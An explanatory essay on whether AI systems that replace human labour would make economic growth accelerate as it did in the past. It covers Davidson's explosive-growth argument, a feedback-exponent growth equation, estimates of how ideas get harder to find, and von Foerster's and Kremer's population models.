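# Would AI-driven growth have to accelerate the way past economic growth did?

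## The argument from past growth to AI-driven growth

Economists measure the world's economic growth by the yearly rise in gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. GWP now grows by about 3% a year. For most of the past ten thousand years it grew by a small fraction of one percent a year. A common explanation for the change is a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. AI systems that could do human work, including research, might take the place of people in that loop, because an economy that produces more can also build more AI systems. The question is whether growth would then have to accelerate as it did before, or whether a similar loop could lead to quite different growth.

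### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate can also be expressed as a doubling time. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives roughly the number of years an economy needs to double: 23 years at 3%, 230 years at 0.3% and 2,300 years at 0.03%. This approximation is less accurate at high rates, and at 30% the actual doubling time is about 2.6 years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year. He was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) illustrates such growth with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from about 1880 to 1950 and would have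 taken seven years if growth had been ten times as fast.

Growth is exponential when the yearly percentage stays the same. An economy of size 100 that grows 10% a year goes to 110, then 121, then 133, and its doubling time never changes. In super-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the growth rate is a tenth of a percentage point for each unit of the economy's size. At 100 the economy grows by 10%, at 110 by 11%, and at 122 by 12.2%, so after three years it is at 137, only slightly above the exponential economy's 133. After ten years, the exponential economy is at 259, while the other is at 613 and will grow by 61% in the next year. This second economy is an example of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as a power of the economy's size. If the growth compounds continuously instead of once a year, the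 formula reaches infinity after exactly ten years, which is a good reason to doubt its predictions near that point.

Explosive growth is easy to confuse with super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises over time. An economy that grew at a steady 40% a year for decades would be growing explosively, but only exponentially. If its growth rate instead rose from 1% to 2% a year over a century, its growth would be super-exponential but too slow to call explosive.

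### Why ideas can make a loop stronger

Economists describe output as the result of several inputs: labour, capital (machines and buildings), land, and the level of technology. An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people can spend part of this year's output on machines for next year. Land is a fixed factor because more output can't increase it. Labour is accumulable where food is scarce, since more output means that more children survive. In a rich country, more output mostly makes the existing people richer rather than adding to their number.

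Adding machines alone eventually does little to increase an economy's output. Davidson gives the example of building a billion first-rate laptops and giving them to the workers who would gain most. A second billion would still help, but after ten billion, another billion would make little difference because there would not be enough people to use them.

Two factories can use the same solar panel design at the same time, but not the same machine. Economists therefore call ideas non-rival, a point Davidson takes from the economist Paul Romer's 1990 work. If every factory in the world were copied along with its workers, output would double without anyone having to invent anything again, because the copies would use existing designs. If technology also became twice as productive, output would quadruple. Doubling all the inputs, including technology, would therefore more than double output, which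 economists call increasing returns.

A shortage of land weakens the effect without necessarily cancelling it. Say that land accounts for a third of output, a figure at the high end of the range. In the standard formula, doubling workers and machines on the same land then multiplies output by about 1.6 instead of 2. Add doubled technology and the factor is about 3.2, still comfortably more than 2. So if output can raise both the number of workers and the stock of ideas, each round of the loop may be stronger than the last. (It may also be weaker, if new ideas become hard enough to find.)

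### Davidson's argument, step by step

Davidson starts from the historical record, in which growth accelerated before about 1880. In the data he uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold rises took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. The early data are poor, and he allows that growth may have been flat from 5000 BCE until about 1600. But it is hard to deny that growth is much faster now. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the report, points out that people below a certain income starve, and that the average American income today is about 100 times that minimum. At a steady 2% a year, incomes would have grown from that minimum to today's level in roughly 230 years, so they must have grown far more slowly for nearly all of history.

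Davidson attributes much of the past acceleration in growth to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people came up with more ideas. His companion post illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a population needs 100 new ideas, such as better ways of farming or customs that prevent illness, in order to double. A small population takes 3,000 years to come up with them. Once it has doubled, more people are thinking, so the next 100 ideas take only 1,000 years, and the 100 after that only 300. Several well-known growth models share this mechanism, but it is contested. Davidson himself says that most papers on very long-run growth instead emphasize a single structural change around the industrial revolution.

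A deliberately extreme thought experiment extends the argument to AI. In it, Google announces tomorrow that it has robots that can do any task a human worker can, at lower cost. Total labour is now human labour plus robot labour. A firm can spend its output on more robots, so labour can again be accumulated, and ideas lead to more output, output to more robots, and robots to more ideas. Davidson calls such a loop "closely analogous" to the old one. It works only if the machines can replace people very widely, including in frontier research, starting businesses and running factories. If an essential task still needs a person, the supply of people can limit the whole process, as it did in the laptop example.

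Davidson concludes that because growth was super-exponential the last time labour was accumulable, "our default expectation" should be that it will be super-exponential again.

Davidson has a second argument that does not depend on ancient history. Economists have built models to explain the steady growth of the past century. Many of these models also produce accelerating growth if machines can replace workers, because a shortage of workers no longer limits what more machines can do. Someone who dismisses the evidence from ancient history can therefore still reach Davidson's conclusion, provided they trust models of the twentieth century to hold when workers are no longer scarce. The two arguments are not fully independent, since their mathematics partly overlaps.

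### Three periods compared

Davidson summarises the historical argument by comparing three periods. Before 1880, more ideas led to more output and more output led to more people, so total labour was accumulable and GWP grew at an increasing rate. Since 1880, more output has made people richer instead of more numerous, because of the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as incomes rose. Labour is no longer accumulable, and growth has been roughly constant. In the scenario with AI robots, more output leads to more AI systems, so labour is accumulable again and GWP grows at an increasing rate.

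The last of those entries is a forecast, while the other growth patterns are observations. The comparison has some force because of the middle period, when one link of the loop went missing and acceleration stopped at about the same time. That is what one would expect if the link mattered. If acceleration had continued until today, the loop would be just one of many things present throughout. But the middle period is a single episode, and plenty of other things changed in the decades around 1900.

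Sceptics also like to cite the same middle period. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a magazine debate on AI and explosive growth, observes that electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed the material world while growth in the United States stayed near 2% a year. Davidson's answer is that those technologies did only part of the work and left the rest to people, so they never made labour something that could be accumulated. This seems logically sound, but if earlier technologies aren't a fair test of the claim about AI, they can't confirm it either, and the AI entry in the comparison rests on the analogy with people.

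### How likely Davidson thinks it is

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth above one third if AI robots, or AI with a similar effect, are developed. He puts the chance that such AI arrives early enough above 30%, which gives a chance of more than 10% for explosive growth by 2100. These figures are lower bounds, and his central estimates, in an appendix, are higher. He gives an 80% chance that AI robots would tend to drive explosive growth if nothing unforeseen got in the way, and a 75% chance that nothing would, which comes to about 60%. Combined with a roughly 45% chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2080, that yields about 30% for explosive growth by 2100. He writes that on another day he might put this final figure as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

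Others think this far too high. In a forum discussion, Davidson agrees that two of his reviewers gave explosive growth much lower probabilities than he does. Jones accepts that growth accelerated enormously in the past, whether smoothly or in one jump, but still calls growth of 30% "very unlikely". One of his reasons concerns Davidson's argument that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise has a precedent. Jones objects that the ratio depends on the starting point. Growth has risen a hundredfold if one starts from 0.03%, and the ratio is infinite if one starts from zero, which presumably nobody would take as evidence that infinite growth is possible. He puts more weight on the absolute rise of about three percentage points, and nothing in history resembles a rise of almost thirty.

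Davidson concedes part of this and replies by imagining an economist in 1600 who has seen growth rise by at most 0.3 percentage points. The same reasoning would have led her to wrongly dismiss 3% growth. He adds that the starting rate should be one that societies sustained over several doublings of output, which rules out starting at zero. His reply shows that "it has never happened" is a weak objection, but it does little to show that 30% growth is likely, and he says he doesn't offer it as proof. Davidson and Jones are closer on how long such growth could last. Sustained 30% growth would make people about a thousand times richer within roughly 25 years. Jones finds that barely imaginable, but he grants that a limited period, such as a decade, is more plausible.

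### What "the same path" could mean

The claim that AI would put growth back on its old path can mean several things, and Davidson's three periods support some of them more than others.

The weakest claim is about the shape of growth, meaning that the growth rate would again keep rising. It leaves open how quickly. If an economy is growing at 3% and every doubling in its size raises the growth rate by 46%, it will be growing at 29% after six doublings, or some 68 years. An increase of 46% per doubling is about the average in a model that Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to twelve thousand years of GWP estimates. If every doubling instead raises the rate by only a tenth, from 3% to 3.3% at first, the rate still keeps rising, but growth of 30% is about 24 doublings and more than two centuries away. The economy would by then have to be some 17 million times its present size, and it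 would very likely meet a physical limit before reaching it.

A stronger claim is that growth would rise along the particular curve fitted to history. People who quote dates for explosive growth often rely on this claim. Roodman's model gives 2043 as the median first year of explosive growth. Davidson built a variant that keeps the accelerating mechanism but starts from the growth rates of recent decades. Its median is 2082, or 2093 if recent data get more weight than ancient data. Models with the same accelerating shape can therefore give dates up to 50 years apart. Neither model includes any information about when capable AI will arrive, and Davidson doubts that any model is a reliable guide to growth after it does. Growth might also follow the historical curve up to 30% a year and then level off, and Davidson expects physical limits to end the acceleration eventually.

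The new loop might also run at a different speed from the old one at comparable stages. People take almost two decades to grow up, and even a well-fed population needs about a generation to double. AI systems multiply as fast as someone can build and run them. If that is much faster, growth could follow its old pattern on a much shorter timetable. Davidson cautiously allows a few decades between AI that can do any remote job and growth of 30%, but he thinks years are more likely. For growth to stay on the historical curve, the AI loop would have to run faster than the human loop ever could, because the curve's next stretch has output doubling every two or three years, and no human population can multiply at anything like that rate.

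Growth could also be very fast without accelerating. If an AI workforce doubled every 25 years, about the pace of a fast-growing human population, and research became harder quickly enough, the growth rate would not rise at all. Or technology might reach a ceiling while machines did all the work. Growth would then settle at a constant rate that depends on how much of its output the economy reinvests, and Davidson notes that this rate could be very high.

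This matters for reading his odds, which are for growth above 30% a year. In the appendix, that growth has to last for more than ten years. The inference from the three periods is about a growth rate that keeps rising. Such a rate will pass 30% at some point if nothing stops it, but the resemblance between the loops isn't enough to determine how soon that would happen or whether something would stop it first.

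Davidson does not claim that acceleration is necessary. He writes in the companion post that his arguments "don't prove that advanced AI would drive explosive growth". He treats acceleration as the default, to be expected until someone finds a difference that matters, and he names two places to look. One can deny that the ideas loop explains past acceleration, in which case restoring the loop need not bring acceleration back. Or one can accept the history but deny that AI systems would play the part that people played. He also gives a 20% probability to AI robots having no tendency to drive explosive growth, mostly because no existing theory may fit an economy in which machines can replace workers altogether.

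## How the same feedback loop can give different growth curves

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, draws the economy as a single factory. Labour, machines, skills and technology go in, output comes out, and arrows lead from the output back to the inputs that people reinvest in. In his numerical example, every input starts at 1, and so does yearly output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to raise each input by 1. Doubling labour, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. People now have four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation each input gains 4, going from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

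The arrows alone don't produce this acceleration. Suppose they all stay in place but two numbers change. Land is scarce, so doubling labour, machines and skills multiplies output by only 1.4. Technology also gets harder to improve, so an extra unit takes four times as many resources at level 2 as at level 1. Output still feeds every input and grows without limit, but its growth rate falls, from a factor of 2.8 in the first generation to 2.1 in the second and 1.9 in the third.

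In a rough research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) make the same point with doublings. Suppose 200 units of input yield 20 units of output a year, and people turn 2 of those into new inputs, so inputs grow by 1%. Once there are 400 units of input, 1% growth takes 4 new units, which requires 40 units of output at the same rate of reinvestment. Growth therefore stays at 1% if output has exactly doubled, speeds up if it has more than doubled, and slows down if it has less than doubled, even though the feedback loop is positive in all three cases.

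### One equation with three kinds of solution

A single equation covers all three cases. It makes the yearly rise in output, Y, depend on output itself:

dY/dt = a · Y^(1+B)

The left side is the speed at which output rises. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, a · Y^B. Here a is the growth rate when output is 1, and B is the feedback exponent, which determines how the growth rate changes with the size of the economy. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the rate doubles if B is 1, stays the same if B is 0 and halves if B is −1.

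If B is zero, an economy that starts with an output of 1 follows the exponential curve Y = e^(at). For any other B, the trick is to look at Y^(−B), which changes at the constant rate −aB. Solving for Y gives

Y = (1 − aBt)^(−1/B)

If B is positive, the bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/(aB), when output becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth. If B is negative, the bracket grows steadily and output rises as a power of time, for example as the square of time if B is −0.5. Output then has no upper limit, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

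Take three economies that all start with an output of 1 and growth of 3% a year, compounding continuously. Their output develops as follows:

| Years | B = 0.55 | B = 0 | B = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 24 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 4,300 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

A value of 0.55 for B matches the 46% rise per doubling in Roodman's model of world history. After ten years, the fastest of these economies is only about 5% larger than the slowest, a difference a bad recession could hide. After 60 years, the first is growing at 300% a year, the second still at 3% and the third at 1.6%. The first economy's output would become infinite after 60.6 years, so the figure of 4,300 is mostly due to year 60 being so close to that date.

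Doubling a makes everything happen in half the time without changing the shape of either curve. The accelerating economy then reaches infinity after 30 years instead of 60, and the slowing one reaches 3.6 after 30 years instead of 60.

### Starting at 30% a year

Suppose the economy with B = −0.5 starts out growing at 30% a year. Its output reaches ten times the starting level after about 14 years, and by then growth has fallen to 9.5%, because 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32. After 60 years, output is 100 times the starting level and growth has fallen to 3%.

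Growth in this economy starts at Davidson's threshold for explosive growth and slows from the first day, but people would still live through an enormous change. The accelerating economy that started at 3% takes about 55 years to overtake it. Over a working life, the initial growth rate can therefore matter more than the sign of B. If growth did jump to 30% after capable AI arrived, the jump would not show whether the rate was about to rise further or fall.

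### Where B comes from

The equation so far treats B as a given number. Two further relations are enough to explain where it comes from. The first is about production:

Y = A · X^(1−f)

Here, A is the level of technology and X is the stock of accumulable inputs. X includes machines and buildings, and also workers wherever more output leads to more workers. The number f is the share of income that goes to fixed factors. If land is the only fixed factor and its owners receive a tenth of all income, f is 0.1, and doubling all other inputs multiplies output by 1.87.

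The second relation is about research:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

R is the amount of research going on, whether people or machines do it, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster technology improves when more research happens at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

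The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as technology advances. If β is 3 and λ is 1, an economy that has doubled its technology needs eight times as much research for its next 1% gain. If β is 0, it needs the same amount as before.

Now suppose that people always reinvest the same fraction of output and always spend the same fraction on research. X and R then rise roughly in line with Y. If X is proportional to Y, the production relation implies that A is proportional to Y^f. (At f = 0.5, for example, technology has to double for output to quadruple.) The research relation then makes technology grow at a rate proportional to Y^λ · Y^(−βf). Output grows 1/f times as fast as technology, so its growth rate changes with Y in the same way. The feedback exponent is therefore

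B = λ − βf

Growth accelerates if this is positive, which is the same as saying that λ/f is greater than β.

In their review of economists' models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) give an equivalent condition for an economy in which machines contribute to both production and research. They add that the same model describes the distant past if one replaces the machines with a population that grows in proportion to output. The economist Michael Kremer used a model of this kind in 1993 to explain a million years of population growth. So one set of equations can describe both the human loop and the AI loop, but those equations don't require the two loops to have the same λ, β, f or a.

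Those numbers matter a great deal. With λ = 1 and β = 3, a moderate change in the share of fixed factors is enough to reverse the result:

| Share of fixed factors (f) | B | Growth rate after each doubling of output | Time for growth to go from 3% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 62% higher | 43 years |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 7% higher | 300 years |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 13% lower | never |

At f = 0.3, growth accelerates, but output would have to be ten billion times as large before growth reached 30%, so in practice the economy resembles one with steady growth.

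The times in the table are somewhat too short, because machines take time to accumulate. The derivation assumes that the stock of machines keeps pace with output, which is true when growth is slow. But when output grows much faster than machines wear out, the stock falls behind, and growth still accelerates but less strongly. In the extreme case, B in the first row drops from 0.7 to about 0.2.

### What counts as fixed

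Human labour, like natural resources, is a fixed factor in rich countries today. Davidson considers an economy in which machines account for about 40% of both production and research, and people do most of the rest. Only the machines' part can grow with output, so the left side of the condition is 0.4 divided by 0.6, or about 0.67, far below a β of 3. For growth to accelerate, the machines' share would have to rise above 75% in both production and research. Davidson wrote in 2021 that current trends made this unlikely within the next couple of decades, though it could happen by the end of the century.

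If machines could replace workers in every task, natural resources would be the main fixed factor left. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at less than 5%. With f = 0.05 and λ = 1, λ/f is 20, well above the usual estimates of β. If there were no fixed factor, growth would accelerate for any value of β.

They also consider an economy in which machines do all the research while production still needs people. More machines then add little to output unless technology advances, so f is effectively 1 and growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Here λ is only a third of β, so growth doesn't accelerate. Technology can then grow steadily in the long run only if the population grows. Automating research raises technology's growth rate from a third of the population's growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. Progress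 may be much faster for a period first, while spending on automated research rises rapidly. But even when AI systems produce ideas, ideas raise output, and output pays for more AI systems, output per person may end up growing by only half a percent a year.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

To estimate β, economists compare how fast research effort grows with how fast technology improves. If technology grows at a steady rate while the number of researchers keeps rising, the extra researchers must only be making up for the growing difficulty of improving technology. In the research relation, β/λ then equals the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of technology. If research effort grows by 3% a year and technology by 1%, β is three times λ.

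The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found across a range of industries, products and firms that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. For example, doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Davidson takes a β of 3.1 from this work, assuming that λ is 1. He considers this cautious because other estimates of β are lower, which makes acceleration more likely.

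We can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from data of this kind, and here it is about one third. As Trammell and Korinek point out, both numbers could be very low or both very high. The ratio is enough to determine whether growth accelerates, because the condition that λ/f exceeds β is the same as the condition that λ/β exceeds f. An estimate of one third means that growth accelerates as long as fixed factors account for less than a third of output. But the strength of the acceleration depends heavily on the individual values. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.9, the ratio is still one third, but at f = 0.1 the feedback exponent is 0.21 instead of 0.7.

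The ratio is also uncertain, partly because research has drawn in a growing share of the population, so the average researcher may be less able than before. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who correct for this and get a ratio of about three fifths. For semiconductors, the ratio is about 5, assuming chip research has not benefited from advances in other industries. Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, and chip companies did need many more researchers, but the efficiency of chips grew about five times as fast as the research workforce. However, one unusually successful industry is a poor guide to the whole economy, and much of what people buy contains few chips.

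Estimates from longer stretches of history tend to give a lower β. Charles Jones used a β of 0.5 in his 2001 model of economic history. He did not estimate it but tried several values and kept the one that seemed to fit best. The figures that Davidson reports for Roodman's model imply a β of 0.8 for the period since 10,000 BCE and 2.3 for the period since 1000 CE. The difficulty of finding new ideas may really have risen faster in modern times. Davidson also suspects that the estimate from ancient data includes the effect of one-off changes, such as better institutions for research, which would make ideas look easier to find than they were.

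These numbers allow a rough comparison of the two loops. In a farming economy where land's share is again one third, a figure Kremer based on sharecropping contracts, a λ of 1 and Jones's β of 0.5 give a B of 0.83. In an economy where machines do all the work, an f of 0.05 and a β of 3.1 give a B of 0.85. The two values are close only by coincidence, since land was scarce and ideas were easy to find in the farming economy, while the reverse is true in the automated one. With a β of 3.1, the farming economy's B would have been just below zero. If a quarter of the automated economy's output depended on something it could not multiply, its B would fall to about 0.2.

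### Returns to everything that accumulates

Davidson's report focused largely on whether labour can be accumulated. In his review of the report, *Comments on GWP Growth*, Anton Korinek proposes a more general rule, which is to list all the inputs that matter for production, pick out those that more output can increase, and ask what happens when all of those inputs double.

If output less than doubles when the inputs in the loop double, returns are decreasing, and growth dies out unless something outside the loop, such as a growing population, sustains it. If output exactly doubles, returns are constant and growth is steady. If it more than doubles, returns are increasing and growth accelerates. Growth can also accelerate under constant returns if something outside the loop adds to it. Davidson accepted the suggestion and edited his report.

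The rule needs some care because technology counts as one of the inputs. Doubling both X and A would more than double output in every row of the table above, which suggests that all three economies accelerate, although one of them doesn't. But doubling research doesn't double technology. With λ = 1 and β = 3, it eventually raises technology by about 26%. At f = 0.3, doubling the accumulable inputs multiplies output by 1.62, and the better technology brings this to 2.05, just over double. At f = 0.4, the result is 1.91, just under double. Davidson and colleagues describe this doubling test, and it agrees with the sign of B in each case.

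Growth can therefore accelerate without anything like an expanding workforce. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy that accumulates data and machines. Data have steeply diminishing returns but, unlike machines, do not wear out. As both accumulate, machines take over more tasks until human labour hardly matters. In the model, the combination of data and machines makes output infinite in finite time. The rule also weakens the analogy with past growth. However plentiful AI systems made labour, growth would still slow if some other essential input stayed fixed and its share was large enough.

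Several loops in an economy may also be too weak to cause acceleration separately but strong enough together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, distinguish a technological loop, in which progress in one research field helps the others, from an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the two loops overcomes the diminishing returns to ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) first analyses better algorithms with computing power and data held constant. When it then lets higher output pay for more computing power and generate more data, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration also depends on those loops. An estimate of B for one loop alone, such as AI systems improving their own software, is therefore not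 an estimate for the whole economy.

All of this assumes that λ, β and f stay constant as the economy grows. For λ, this is a strong assumption, because it implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot-making factory more productive. However many of today's engineers joined the team, they couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it. So only a limited number of researchers can be useful at once, and that number rises only as the tools for dividing and combining their work improve.

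In Trammell's model, the same loop of automated research can have three outcomes, even if historical data suggest an explosion. If the tools for working in parallel improve at least as quickly as the amount of research grows, technology explodes as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, it still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell adds that hardly anyone has studied how quickly these tools improve, so we can't tell from past growth rates alone which case applies.

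Korinek worries more broadly about treating any growth law as permanent. He draws a comparison with the size of living things, which stayed microscopic for billions of years and then increased faster and faster up to the dinosaurs. Someone who extrapolated that curve would expect animals tall enough to reach the moon. The equation with a constant B describes an economy only as long as its structure stays the same, and replacing workers with machines would change that structure. That is a reason to work out f, λ and β afresh for an AI economy instead of reusing a value of B that fits the past.

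### Shape, speed and level

Some differences between people and AI systems change B, and with it the shape of the growth curve. These include differences in the share of inputs that output cannot increase, how well research can be divided among many workers, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. If such a difference turns B from positive to negative, growth slows down no matter how fast it started.

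Others change a, which affects only the speed of growth. A machine takes less time to build than a person takes to grow up, it may work faster, and its owners may reinvest more of what it earns. If a is ten times as large, the economy reaches every point on its curve in a tenth of the time, so an economy that was going to slow down still does, but sooner.

Other improvements raise the level of output once and have no further effect. Depending on B, such a gain can raise the growth rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose an improvement doubles output overnight. An economy growing steadily at 3% in effect skips 23 years and keeps growing at 3%. With B = 0.55, the economy skips 19 years, its growth rate jumps from 3% to 4.4%, and its output becomes infinite after 41 years instead of 61. With B = −0.5, growth drops from 3% to 2.1%, because a larger economy of that type grows more slowly.

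It isn't always obvious whether a difference changes a or B. If AI systems work ten times as fast as people and stay at that speed, only a changes. But if every improvement in technology also makes them faster, the effect grows with the economy and becomes part of B. Copying the best AI researcher improves the quality of research once, but it may also change the shape of growth, because the average researcher would no longer get worse as research expands. Ekerdt and Wu's correction for that decline in quality nearly doubles the ratio of λ to β.

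Coordination is another example. Trammell expects that automated researchers could share code and results without years of training, which might cause a large one-time jump in the limit on how many can usefully work together. If that limit then rose only slowly, a fast-growing number of AI researchers would reach it again later.

The supply of computer chips can also fall under more than one heading. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Adding them once would double the research workforce, but the effect would fade as ideas got harder to find. However, the stock's computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months for six years. Whether it can keep growing at close to that pace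 depends on how much additional output each new batch of chips makes possible and how much more the next batch costs.

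## Whether past growth followed one accelerating curve

If one positive value of B fitted thousands of years of growth across very different societies, that would be good evidence for the ideas loop. But an economy can also go from very slow to fast growth in one or two jumps. Both histories begin with almost no growth and end with about 3% a year, yet they have different implications for AI. To tell them apart, we need growth rates for periods when people rarely counted the population and measured output even less often.

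### The population formula of 1960

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a formula for world population:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The population doubles each time half of the remaining years pass. Its growth rate is about 1 divided by the years left, so it grows about 1% a year when 100 years are left and 10% a year when 10 are left. The population becomes infinite at 2026.87, and the paper gives this date as Friday, 13 November 2026.

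They had fitted the formula to 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. They also had a reason for expecting this shape. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills. But people can communicate and work together, so a larger population may cope better with nature and grow faster. The date was partly a joke. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite.

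The formula held up surprisingly well for more than three decades. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, compared with 5.3 billion in the estimates collected by Kremer (1993) in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. The population was ahead of the formula in 1987, when Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to that date. Then it fell behind. The formula gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when the population was a little over 6 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when it was just under 8 billion. For early October 2026, about five weeks before November 13, the formula gives well over a trillion.

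Population growth fell behind the formula much earlier than these totals suggest. According to Roodman, it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. By 1980 it was already below the formula's rate, but the population itself took about another 15 years to drop below the predicted level. A formula can therefore keep fitting the size of something for years after it stops fitting the growth rate.

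Von Foerster and his colleagues' extrapolation had the population doubling an unlimited number of times in the 66 years after 1960, far more often than in the whole of the record they had used. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date when the population would become infinite to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They thought the extrapolation was modest because it went only 4% beyond the period covered by their data, but that percentage is misleading for a curve whose doublings keep getting faster.

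### Kremer's model and five isolated regions

Kremer gave the same curve an economic explanation. His model assumes that people in the past always had more children when incomes rose above subsistence, so better technology led to larger populations rather than higher incomes. With a fixed amount of land, the population that technology can feed grows faster than the technology itself, and three times as fast if land accounts for a third of output.

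His other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Together, the assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size:

growth rate of population = (g/f) · population

The constant g measures how inventive each person is, and f is land's share of output. This is the growth equation with B = 1. Kremer showed that growth still accelerates when ideas get harder to find, though with a smaller exponent. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, and land's share is a third, the exponent is about two thirds.

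He tested the prediction on population estimates that start with 125,000 people a million years ago and reach 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The result was similar when he used only the period after 200 BCE, and three other sets of population estimates also showed faster growth at higher population.

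The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks, because growth rates before 1700 were all close to zero. Most of the variation comes from the last few centuries, and almost any explanation of modern growth has to include a rise in that period. Kremer anticipated this objection and compared long stretches of earlier history. Population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. He took this as evidence that growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. His results on whether the industrial revolution changed the relationship depend on the sample. He found no break in 1800 when he used all the data, but he could find one if he stopped in 1960, before population growth began to slow.

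His most original evidence comes from geography. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges between several parts of the world. The separated regions started with similar technology, but their people could not learn from each other for thousands of years. If larger populations produce more ideas, the largest region should have had the most advanced technology by about 1500, when Europeans re-established contact.

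| Region | Land area (km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even some of the mainland's tools, such as boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had also lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if Flinders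 Island is included.

Those odds assume that every order was otherwise equally likely. But a larger landmass also has more species to domesticate and more varied climates, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors didn't matter. The ranking is also clearer for technology than for population density, since Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia. Still, the comparison supports the link from people to ideas without relying on estimates of world population in 5000 BCE. It doesn't measure how strong that link was, so it cannot distinguish a B of 1 from a B of 0.3.

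### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman used output instead of population because he considers it a better indicator of how much a society can innovate. His series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It begins at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at $73.6 trillion. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so for nearly the whole period, output in his series grows mostly because population does. His early data therefore depend on the kind of population estimates that Kremer used.

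Roodman added randomness to the growth equation, so that a shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth. A plague that kills a third of the population, for example, also leaves fewer people to come up with ideas in the next century. Researchers more commonly fit a smooth curve and treat each data point's distance from it as an error with no later effect. Roodman simulated history many times from the same starting point in 10,000 BCE. One of the first twenty simulated economies became infinite by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE. Real history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

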